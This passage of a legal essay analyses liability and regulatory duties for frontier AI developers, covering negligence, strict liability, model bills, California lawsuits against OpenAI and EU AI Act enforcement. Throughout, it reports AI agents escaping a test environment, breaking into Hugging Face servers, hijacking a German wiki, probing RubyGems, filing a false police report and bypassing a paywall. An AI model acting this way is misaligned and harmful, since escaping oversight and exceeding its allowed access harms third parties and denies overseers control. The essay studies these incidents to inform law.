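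The duty also begins before a model goes on sale. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues imagined researchers testing a model's abilities by asking it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines, and the company may be liable for failing to guard against this. In 2026 OpenAI's agents did escape a test environment, so developers will now struggle to argue that such an escape was unforeseeable.

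Negligence law mainly covers physical injury and property damage. If an AI cyberattack shuts down a payment system for a week, a shop that loses sales but suffers no physical damage will often recover nothing. This gap matters less for catastrophes, which nearly always kill people or destroy property.

### Care in an industry with few customs

To decide whether a defendant took reasonable care, courts usually look at what others in the same industry do. This comparison is easy for lifts and bridges but harder for frontier models, because only a handful of companies build them and those companies change their safety methods with almost every release.

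A developer isn't excused because its industry has few safety customs or poor ones. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey after their crews, who had no working radios, missed the weather warnings. Hardly any tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. By the same reasoning, a developer that never tested whether its model could help someone make a pathogen couldn't defend itself by showing that its rivals had skipped the test too.

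If most companies follow a voluntary safety standard, courts treat a developer's failure to follow it as strong evidence of negligence, but following it is not a complete defence. Courts usually treat safety regulations the same way unless the legislature has told them otherwise. The safety frameworks that large developers must publish under SB 53 may therefore matter more as evidence in negligence trials than as a source of fines, since a jury can compare what a company promised with what it did. But this also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep its promises vague.

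### When a criminal misuses the model

If the families of the 30 hospital patients sue the developer whose model the criminals used, the developer will say that the blame lies with the criminals, who chose to attack.

Modern courts usually reject this defence if the misuse was foreseeable, and developers have been warning about AI cyberattacks for years. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cites a Florida precedent. Anthrax sent through the post killed a newspaper photo editor there in 2001, and his widow sued the US government and a contractor over security at laboratories that held anthrax. The state's supreme court held in 2008 that a laboratory has a duty to guard such substances against theft and misuse. A developer that lets thieves copy the weights of a dangerous model would be in a similar position.

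Companies aren't always liable for harm they could foresee. Courts have often refused to let shooting victims sue gun makers, although shootings are foreseeable, and car dealers have no duty to check that their customers hold driving licences. Each American state has its own negligence law, so victims of the same attack might win damages in one state and have their case dismissed in another.

The families must also connect the developer's carelessness to the attack. If the developer skipped some tests, they must show that the tests would have revealed the danger, that the developer would then have blocked it, and that the criminals wouldn't have switched to another company's model. Ramakrishnan expects courts to be lenient about this when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of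 a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain decided not to search for a sailor who had last been seen more than five hours earlier. The shipowner had to pay full damages, though nobody could show that a search would have saved the sailor.

This leniency helps most when evidence is missing. It would help the hospital families less if the missing safeguard had only a 40 percent chance of stopping the attack, the same as the missing rule.

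### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Most scholars who write about AI liability want to replace negligence with something stricter. Ramakrishnan would keep it as the main rule, mostly because it is broad enough to cover nearly all of the many ways frontier models can cause harm. Products liability, the law on defective goods, is narrower and covers only products that somebody has sold or distributed. A federal judge in Florida ruled in 2025 that a chatbot is a product, but products liability still wouldn't cover a model stolen from its developer's servers, or the attack on Hugging Face, in which the main model was an unreleased prototype.

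He also argues that negligence law takes account of a model's benefits to people who don't pay for them. Suppose a chatbot tells users the safe dose of a common medicine, and for every ten accidental overdoses this prevents, one person uses the answer to harm themselves. If the developer must pay for every harm regardless of fault but earns nothing for the overdoses it prevents, it will probably make the chatbot refuse to answer. If it must pay only when giving the answer was unreasonable, it can let the chatbot keep answering.

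Ramakrishnan thinks judges should extend negligence law in two ways. The first is to cover harms that negligence law mostly ignores, such as a company's AI sales agent defrauding a customer. He thinks courts should borrow from criminal law and the law on deliberate wrongs to give developers a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or fraud if a person did it.

His other proposal is a "behavioral malfunction" rule. If a model does something plainly unacceptable, such as encouraging a user's suicide, a jury could infer without other evidence that the developer was careless. Victims would otherwise need expert witnesses, and most experts on frontier models have worked for the developers, hold shares in them or depend on them for access.

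The malfunction rule would suit a case like Hugging Face well, because agents that break into another company have obviously malfunctioned. It would help the victims of an engineered pathogen less, because a model that answers a terrorist's biology questions accurately may appear to be working properly. The victims might still have to prove which safeguards the developer should have added.

### Strict liability

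Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The common law already applies this rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a city. The case for extending it to frontier AI is that a few companies profit from a risk that care can't eliminate, while the people they endanger can't avoid the risk or easily prove fault.

Judges are unlikely to hold AI developers strictly liable without legislation, but a legislature could make them so. Courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and they usually don't apply strict liability to makers of dangerous things once those things have left the makers' control.

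The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, a leading supporter of the idea, argues that negligence depends only on whether a company took the available precautions. If a model does something terrible that no known test could have predicted, the company may have taken all of them. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be negligent. In 2014, for instance, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take.

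This reply works if the developer released a model despite a serious known risk, but not if most experts reasonably thought the model was safe. In the second case, victims would get nothing under negligence law, whereas strict liability would compensate them. That is a good argument for strict liability as a way to pay victims, even if it has little effect on how developers behave.

Strict liability may make developers less careful about the worst disasters. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets choosing between three safety programmes to guard against a disaster that would cause $200 billion in damage. The most the developer can lose is $5 billion. The table shows what each programme would cost under strict liability, including its price and the expected loss from a disaster.

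| Programme | Price | Chance of disaster | Expected cost to the developer | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The comprehensive programme is by far the best for society, but the basic one is cheapest for the developer. Negligence law could improve this outcome. If courts accepted the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer could spend $50 million on it and owe nothing after a disaster, which is less than the $60 million it would otherwise expect to pay.

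Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would also give the developer a reason to adopt the comprehensive programme, but the reason is too weak on his own numbers. The comprehensive programme would cost the developer $200 million even if it removed all liability, while buying the basic one and risking bankruptcy would cost $60 million. A regulator who could stop the developer's work until it adopted the comprehensive programme wouldn't have this problem.

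### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil accepts that ordinary damages can't deter a disaster too large for any company to pay for. He proposes that when something smaller goes wrong, courts add punitive damages to the compensation, to charge the developer for the larger risk it took with other people's lives. This differs from the normal use of punitive damages, which is to punish outrageous conduct.

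Suppose releasing a certain model carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. The expected loss is $100 million, but the developer can ignore most of it because it could never pay $1 trillion. The release also carries a 1-in-100 chance of a near miss, in which the same weakness causes $20 million in damage. If a court would add $10 billion in punitive damages after a near miss, the developer's expected penalty is also $100 million, so it has to take the whole risk of catastrophe into account when it decides whether to release the model.

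The US Supreme Court would probably not allow this award. It said in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, and here they are 500 times the compensation. Most states also require malice or recklessness for punitive damages. Weil would drop that requirement, so legislatures would have to change the law.

The award also depends on a probability that nobody knows. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 1,000,000 rather than 1 in 10,000, the right figure would be $100 million instead of $10 billion. A jury has no reliable way to choose between these probabilities, just as a government cannot measure how far a proposed rule would reduce the risk. Still, some charge for near misses seems better than none, because ordinary compensation reflects only the damage, and an incident can do little damage yet show that a company has lost control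 of its models.

### Shared liability and a model bill

Victims of an AI attack may never find out whose model the attacker used. American courts faced a similar problem with DES, a drug that harmed the daughters of women who took it during pregnancy. By the time the daughters fell ill, many couldn't tell which company had made their mothers' pills. The Supreme Court of California decided in 1980 that each maker could be liable in proportion to its share of the market.

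If three AI companies with 50, 30 and 20 percent of the market had to split a $1 billion loss by market share, they would pay $500 million, $300 million and $200 million. But unlike the DES pills, AI models are not all equally dangerous. A developer whose model would have refused to help the attacker would still have to pay for harm caused by its rivals' carelessness.

The nuclear industry shares losses in another way. Under a 1957 American law, all reactor operators must contribute if the damage from an accident at any one plant exceeds that plant's insurance. The scheme makes roughly $16 billion available and gives each operator a financial reason to care about safety at the least careful plants. It also caps the industry's liability, so the public would bear much of the cost of a very large accident.

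In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published a model bill that combines strict and shared liability. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* is a draft for any American state to adopt. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and makes them strictly liable for any of these harms:

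- the deaths of at least 100 people, or serious injury or illness to at least 500;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion in property damage within a year.

A victim could collect the full amount from any developer that helped create or modify the model, and that developer could then seek contributions from the others. A company that publishes a model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes involving the model or others derived from it. Developers couldn't use contracts to pass the cost to their customers, or escape liability by arguing that the model acted on its own. Businesses that only use a model would be exempt from the act, though other laws would still apply to them.

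The hospital attack killed too few people to count under the first heading, but six days without records or test results in 40 hospitals might well count as disruption of critical infrastructure. If it did, the families would have to prove only that the model caused the harm, not that the developer had been careless or that a particular safeguard would have worked.

The bill limits strict liability to catastrophes, which avoids most of Ramakrishnan's objection about lost benefits. Part of the objection still applies because the bill counts deaths over twelve months together. If hundreds of millions of people asked a chatbot for medical advice, the advice could easily contribute to 100 deaths in a year while preventing thousands, and the developer would be strictly liable for the 100.

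The bill also does nothing about insolvency. It doesn't require developers to carry insurance or hold a minimum amount of money, and it doesn't charge them for near misses. Weil, by contrast, would make developers buy liability insurance.

### From reasonable care to disclosure

California nearly enacted a duty of care for catastrophic AI risk. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent unreasonable risks of mass-casualty attacks and similar harms. Earlier drafts required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, but legislators weakened this after developers objected.

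SB 1047's reasonable care clause would have added to negligence law, which already required reasonable care but applies only once someone has been harmed. Under the bill, the Attorney General could have sued over an imminent threat to public safety before anyone was hurt. The penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. The bill also listed factors for courts to consider, including the quality of the developer's safety plan, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the plans of similar companies. This list would have been useful because the industry had few established practices for courts to consult.

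Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He then asked a group of experts for advice. Their 2025 report emphasized transparency, and SB 53 followed that approach. The law's findings acknowledge that safety depends partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but its binding sections require them only to disclose their precautions, report incidents and keep their published promises.

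A disclosure law like SB 53 is simpler to obey and enforce than a reasonableness standard like SB 1047's, because it is easier to tell whether a company has published a document than whether it has acted reasonably. But under SB 1047 a judge could have found a company's precautions inadequate before a disaster, while under SB 53 a judge can't consider whether they were adequate until somebody gets hurt and sues.

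### California's suit against OpenAI

Two lawsuits filed in San Francisco in November 2026 are attempts to get around this by using general laws that don't require an injured person. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, filed the larger one on 16 November. He had announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in and then subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

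The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two legal theories against OpenAI. One is that the company broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, partly by telling the public that it tested its models securely and under constant monitoring. The other is that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares.

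The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models, ran them in an environment it should have known was flawed, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

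Bonta is seeking court orders to stop the practices and end the nuisance, along with restitution, any profits from the violations, and up to $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation. If each loss of control counted as one violation, the penalties for 80 of them would total up to $400,000. The total could be far larger if the judge counted misleading statements, as in the case against Johnson & Johnson, where a California court upheld about $302 million in penalties in 2022. But for a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests models would probably matter more than the money.

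In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem every major AI developer had identified. The spokesperson added that OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The first point is a poor defence for the same reason that the tug owner couldn't rely on other owners' lack of radios. The improvements are more relevant, because a judge may see less need for an order if OpenAI has already fixed the problem.

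The claim about misleading statements looks easier to prove than the nuisance claim. California courts have interpreted nuisance broadly, and in 2017 an appeals court upheld an order requiring three companies to help pay to remove lead paint from old houses. Oklahoma's highest court rejected a similar theory against an opioid maker in 2021. Lead paint had poisoned children, whereas the attack on Hugging Face reached five customer datasets and injured nobody. Bonta will have to persuade the court that the danger of further escapes is serious enough by itself to count as a nuisance.

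### The nonprofits' suit

The other suit, which quotes AI executives' warnings of catastrophe, is much more ambitious. Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen and two other nonprofits filed it on 12 November to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies from developing more advanced models. The nonprofits rely only on the Unfair Competition Law. They argue that the companies carry on even though they predict catastrophe themselves and know they can't reliably control their systems.

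The complaint also alleges that AI agents, acting without human direction, tried to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico, got into an Australian government health database, filed a false report with the Philadelphia police, and bypassed a paywall to read vote counts in Georgia. These incidents support the claim that the companies don't fully control their models, but they are far from showing that the next model will cause a catastrophe. A judge would surely want to know whether it will before halting an industry.

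The nonprofits also face two preliminary obstacles. First, since 2004, private parties can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property because of the practice they complain about. The state's supreme court made this requirement easier for organizations to meet in 2023, when it accepted that staff time spent responding to a practice can count. Second, California judges can decline to decide such a case if it would require them to settle complex economic policy. The companies will almost certainly argue that whether to halt AI development is a question for legislators, much as governments do when they invoke core policy.

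By early December, none of the companies in either suit had needed to file a formal defence, because defendants in California have 30 days to respond in court after they receive the papers.

### Whether liability can stand in for regulation

Liability fails most obviously when the harm exceeds what a company owns. Insurance might not make up the difference, since Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer facing a judgment it can't pay may take the risk of racing ahead with a more powerful model, because it has little left to lose. No court could enforce liability after a disaster that killed everyone.

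Proof is also difficult, because the company that built a frontier model holds most of the evidence about it. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A family suing after a death could obtain documents through the court, but it would have far less money and expertise than a state government to interpret them.

Liability also gives companies a reason not to look for problems, because a test that reveals a dangerous ability may later help prove that the developer knew of the danger. Companies can also make harm harder to trace. If a developer runs a model on its own servers, its records may show who used it for an attack. Publishing the weights is riskier, yet it may leave victims without any such records. Ramakrishnan suggests two remedies, though he doubts they would be enough. Legislatures could impose extra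 damages on developers that fail to investigate and disclose harm, or make their directors personally liable after a catastrophe if they never hired independent evaluators.

Supporters of liability can fairly reply that it demands less foresight from officials. A regulator has to decide in advance which tests a developer must run, and may choose badly or fall behind the technology. A court can wait to see what went wrong and judge the developer's precautions by what was known at the time. The threat of damages also leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which knows most about its own models. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that companies may find it harder to influence dozens of courts than a single agency.

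These advantages hold for harms that a company can pay for and a court can trace, such as a chatbot that encourages suicides or an agent that empties bank accounts. They are weaker for catastrophes, where the aim is to act before anything goes wrong. Courts are also slow compared with AI development. Hand ruled in the *T.J. Hooper* case four years after the 1928 storm that sank the barges, and ChatGPT was only four years old in December 2026.

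Ramakrishnan has become less confident in liability. He wrote in the Wall Street Journal in September 2024 that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed rules might be premature. By 2026 he thought that highly dangerous abilities were emerging and that governments urgently needed to regulate before harm occurred. He now wants the law to make developers investigate the risks of their models and to give officials or independent experts the power to check their work. These investigations would also make liability work better by giving victims the evidence they now lack.

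## What regulators owe once a law exists

Ramakrishnan wants officials to be able to check developers' work, but they can do so only if a legislature gives them the task. Once it has, courts are much more willing to intervene, because a judge who orders an agency to carry out a statute is enforcing the legislature's policy rather than choosing one.

### "Shall" and "may"

In a statute, "shall" normally imposes a duty on an agency, while "may" normally leaves it a choice. Suppose Congress passed an AI act under which a new agency "shall" set safety standards for any frontier model that, in its judgment, could help someone cause mass deaths, and "may" halt the release of a model that breaks them. If the agency never set any standards, somebody could ask a court to order it to act. If it set them and then let a company release a model that broke them, a lawsuit against the agency would probably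 fail.

The word "shall" doesn't always make an action mandatory. In *Castle Rock*, the case about the restraining order, Colorado's law said that police "shall use every reasonable means" to enforce such orders. The Supreme Court still thought officers had a choice, because police have traditionally decided when to make an arrest. The words "in its judgment" would also give the imaginary agency some freedom, and the leading American case on failure to regulate depended on a nearly identical phrase.

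### *Massachusetts v. EPA*

Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "shall" set standards for emissions from new cars that, in its judgment, contribute to air pollution that may endanger the public. In 1999 a group of organizations asked the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases under this clause. The EPA refused in 2003, saying that it lacked the power and that regulating would be unwise even if it could, partly because voluntary programmes already existed and new rules might weaken the president's position in climate negotiations.

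The U.S. Supreme Court (2007) rejected both of the EPA's reasons for refusing to regulate greenhouse gases, by five votes to four. It held that the EPA could refuse only if it found that these gases do not contribute to climate change, or gave a reasonable explanation of why it could not or would not decide whether they do. Massachusetts could bring the case partly because Congress had given it a right to challenge the refusal. An AI act without such a right would be harder to enforce.

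Under the imaginary act, the agency could not justify refusing to set standards by citing the United States' race with its adversaries, the reason given in President Trump's December 2025 order, unless the act told it to consider that race. Scientific uncertainty would be a stronger justification, because the court accepted that the EPA could decline to regulate if the uncertainty was so profound that it prevented a reasoned judgment. The EPA would have struggled to claim this honestly about the climate, but an AI agency might be able to claim it about extinction. The agency would find it much harder to claim about a particular model that had just helped testers plan the production of a pathogen.

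Justice Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that the act did not say when the EPA had to make its judgment, so the agency could put it off for policy reasons. On that reading, an agency could escape its duty by never deciding, although Scalia was willing to assume that it would need some reasonable basis for waiting. Waiting six months for scientists to finish developing a test seems reasonable, but waiting with no end date does not.

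The ruling required the EPA to give proper reasons for its decision, but it did not require the agency to regulate. In 2009 the EPA found that greenhouse gases endanger the public, and it then set standards for cars, but it repealed the finding in February 2026. A court can make an agency answer the question in its statute, but it cannot make the answer permanent.

### Refusing to enforce

Courts interfere much less when an agency has rules and chooses not to enforce them. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs it had not approved for that purpose. The agency declined, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review such a decision.

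An agency has limited staff and has to choose which violations matter most. It also doesn't coerce anyone when it declines to act. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency's Discretion* adds that the court compared an agency's decision not to enforce to a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges. The presumption against judicial review gives way if the statute contains guidelines for enforcement. The court also left open whether judges could step in if an agency adopted a policy so extreme that it amounted to abandoning its responsibilities.

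That last argument rarely works. A brief by the U.S. Department of Justice describes a case in which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to take enforcement action. The appeals court found no usable standard for judging the refusal in the Atomic Energy Act or the commission's regulations, and it rejected the claim that the commission had abdicated its role. An AI agency that declined to investigate one escaped model would be at least as safe from a lawsuit. It might be vulnerable to one if it announced that it would never enforce its statute against any American developer.

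### Unreasonable delay

An agency can also fail by never finishing what it started. American courts can order an agency to take action that it has "unreasonably delayed", but since a 2004 Supreme Court ruling they can do this only for a specific step that the law requires. A court could therefore consider a claim that an agency had failed to issue a particular standard required by law, but not a demand that it "make AI safe".

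Judges reviewing an agency's delay consider whether Congress set a deadline, what else the agency has to do, and whether the delay endangers people's health or only costs them money. In 2009 the EPA agreed to reconsider its standards for lead paint and lead dust, which can damage children's brains. It had still not proposed a rule in 2017, when an appeals court gave it 90 days to do so. Eight years of delay would make most AI standards useless, so a legislature that wants prompt action should set a deadline in the statute.

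### A polio vaccine and a mortgage broker

Victims who want compensation rather than a court order have to overcome the discretionary function exception, which protects federal policy judgments from lawsuits. They may succeed if the regulator skipped a step the law required.

In May 1979 a two-month-old baby, Kevan Berkovitz, was given an oral polio vaccine. He caught polio from it and was left almost completely paralysed. His family alleged that the government had licensed the vaccine without first receiving safety data its regulations required, and later approved a batch that did not meet its standards. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court unanimously let the case continue. It reasoned that if the law forbids an agency to issue a licence until it has certain data, an official who issues one anyway is not making a policy judgment.

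Lawyers call such steps ministerial. LSU Law's *Ministerial Tasks* gives the example of following a health department's checklist. But under the court's reasoning, if officials had examined the vaccine and mistakenly decided that it met the standards, the government would keep its immunity as long as that decision allowed for policy judgment.

Suppose a federal agency had licensed the criminals' model before the attack on the hospital network. If the law required the agency to examine the developer's cyberattack tests before licensing the model, and the agency never received them, the families could get past the exception. If an official had read the tests and thought the risk acceptable, the families probably could not. Even if the government lost its immunity, the families would still have to show that the agency owed them a duty of care and that the tests would have led it to refuse the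 licence.

In *Cooper v. Hobart* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the official who licensed mortgage brokers in British Columbia owed no duty of care to a broker's investors. The broker, Eron, had collapsed owing about $182 million to more than 3,000 people who had invested through it. One of them, Mary Cooper, alleged that the official had known of serious violations for more than a year before suspending Eron. The court reasoned that the statute made him responsible to the public as a whole. It added that a duty to investors would turn taxpayers into insurers of private investments.

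An AI regulator would similarly be responsible to the public as a whole, so in Canada it would probably owe no duty to individual victims. But Cooper had lost only money, and physical danger to a small, known group can change the result. In 2010 the same court held that government mine inspectors had owed a duty of care to nine men killed by a bomb during a strike, because the inspectors visited the mine often and knew of the danger there. The families still lost, because the inspectors had reasonably relied on legal advice that they could not close the mine. If a regulator learned that AI agents were attacking a particular company and did not warn it, the company's position would be closer to the miners' than to Cooper's.

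### Must the European Commission act?

The EU already has a regulator for frontier AI. Under the AI Act, the Commission "shall have exclusive powers" to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. This clause makes it the only enforcer but does not specify when it must act. The clauses on its specific powers, such as demanding information and imposing fines, use "may". Even if its scientific panel formally alerts it to a dangerous model, the Commission "may" use these powers but does not have to. A few of its tasks are compulsory, such as keeping a public list of models with systemic risk up to date.

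Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows member states and other EU institutions to sue the Commission for failing to do what the law requires. They must first call on the Commission to act. If it has not stated its position within two months, they have two more months to go to court.

Sweden won such a case against the European Commission in 2015. An EU regulation required the Commission to adopt criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones by 13 December 2013. The Commission missed the deadline and argued that it had to study the economic effects first. The General Court held that nothing in the regulation allowed it to wait for that study. The Commission did not adopt the criteria until 2017.

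An action under Article 265 is much weaker when the law does not say that the Commission "shall" act. In 1989 the Court of Justice rejected a Belgian banana trader's attempt to make the Commission sue France, because the Commission was free to decide whether to sue. By the same reasoning, a government could probably force the Commission to publish the list of models but not to fine OpenAI. A flat refusal also counts as stating a position, so the claimant would have to bring a new case to annul the refusal. AI safety groups have even less chance than governments, because private parties can use Article 265 only over measures that would concern them directly.

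The Commission may act anyway. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that broke into other organizations, and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had asked for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The companies had earlier volunteered documents, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, judged them insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*).

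If the investigations open, they will show that a regulator with discretion sometimes uses its powers without a court's help, but not that it was obliged to. The Commission acted after two conspicuous incidents, and it could lawfully have ignored a less prominent warning.

### Whether the Act covers tests

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the break-in at Hugging Face began in a test. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service. An unnamed Commission official answered that the Act becomes enforceable once an escaped model affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes both.

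Scannell's reading fits the words of the exemption better. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and an accidental escape is not deliberate. The Commission can reply that Article 55 makes developers address risks from a model's development, a duty that would mean little if it never applied before release. It can also argue more simply that OpenAI owed duties for its flagship model, Sol, if Sol was already on sale in Europe. The unreleased prototype did most of the damage, but The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* points out that Sol took part too.

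### Which incidents developers must report

Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act's definition, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
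- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Nobody died, and a website for sharing models is probably not critical infrastructure. The incident might count as serious harm to property, or as a breach of data protection rules if the agents obtained personal data. OpenAI reported the incident, but commentators disagree about whether it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that it did, but that future incidents may fall outside the rule. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the exemption for testing probably covered this one.

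Two other incidents were less clearly serious. OpenAI's agents had taken over a disused German wiki as a message board, apparently without stealing anything. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the Commission confirmed a report, while Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says OpenAI never filed one. Euractiv also found that OpenAI had not formally reported an incident in which agents targeted RubyGems, an online store of software packages. Outside researchers revealed that incident and alleged that the agents had looked for a security flaw to exploit. OpenAI said it could not confirm this.

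The EU's voluntary code of practice fills part of the gap. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches and states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a company in doubt has less reason to stay silent. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, notes that under the code, developers should also consider "near misses", which are not mentioned in the Act, when they reassess their own risks. But developers don't have to report near misses to the AI Office, and Meta has not signed the code.

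The American state laws have much the same weakness. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report four kinds of incident, but LawAI points out that three of them require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A regulator that receives reports only of harm will miss failures that caused none but could have warned it of something worse.

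### Depending on the companies

Regulators depend on reporting rules because they have few other ways to find out what happens inside a developer. After the attack on Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, the member who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog." The AI Office had also struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. It can now demand access, but it still has to know what to ask for and understand the answer.

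Enforcing the law takes people who are hard to hire. In July 2026, the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. Many of the people best able to judge a frontier model work for a developer, and an official who hopes to join one may hesitate to antagonize it.

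American aviation regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying its aircraft. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the regulator about a flight control system on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019 after the system repeatedly pushed their noses down, killing 346 people. The regulator had the power to refuse approval but did not know enough to use it.

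A regulator in this position is also harder to sue, because a claimant would have to show that the regulator should have discovered what a developer hid. Under *Heckler*, a shortage of staff is a legitimate reason not to enforce a rule. A legislature can therefore impose a duty on an agency and then excuse it from most of that duty by underfunding it.

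## The objection that regulation would be premature

Many opponents of regulation accept that AI might one day need binding rules on catastrophic risk, but think that making them now would do more harm than good. Officials who know too little about frontier AI to enforce a law on it probably couldn't write a good one either.

### The case for waiting

Legislators who regulate AI early have to guess which abilities of future models will be dangerous, which tests will reveal them and which safeguards will work. Governments have often predicted such things badly. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of the Audio Home Recording Act, which Congress passed in 1992 to deal with home taping. The personal computer soon made the Act mostly obsolete.

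A bad guess written into law can be hard to undo. California's SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which seemed sensible when the legislature passed it in the summer of 2024. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. If the governor had signed SB 1047, legislators would have needed to pass another bill to change the threshold.

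A rule may also prevent benefits that are more certain than the safety it provides. Yun (2024), in *The Folly of AI Regulation*, argues that a rule can fix a specific harm and still leave society worse off if it slows innovation. Nuclear power is a common example. Strict regulation made reactors expensive, so countries burned more fossil fuel, and Winter and Bullock think the resulting air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people.

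Existing law still applies while a government waits. Law & Liberty's *Winning the AI Race* argues that copyright, labour and tax law can settle most disputes about AI, and that courts have barely begun to apply existing doctrines to it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further, holding that the law must not chase technology, however fast technology moves. These arguments are much stronger for copyright than for catastrophes. A court can decide who owns a picture after somebody sues, but liability law works badly when a disaster bankrupts the defendant or kills the claimants.

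Someone can accept that AI is dangerous and still object that regulating it now would be premature. A government that waits for better information might be doing its duty, just as a trustee may postpone repairs to a house until a surveyor has found which wall is unsafe.

### McGinnis on existential risk

The legal scholar John McGinnis applied the objection to existential risk in *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022). He argued that regulators could not tell which lines of research threatened humanity, so their rules would hold back AI progress. He thought the danger was neither imminent nor probable, which made it even harder to identify. He also thought that national rules might help rogue nations and that governments could not verify an international ban. He recommended subsidies for AI that poses no existential threat, because that work would build knowledge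 of the dangers.

His argument about identification was stronger in 2022 than it is now. At that time, a regulator would have had to judge a line of research years before anyone knew what it would produce. Governments can now examine a finished model, and tests can show whether it helps a novice with a pathogen or breaks out of a closed environment. The tests are imperfect, and METR wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. But a rule that applies only to models with a proven dangerous ability doesn't require officials to predict which research will lead to that ability.

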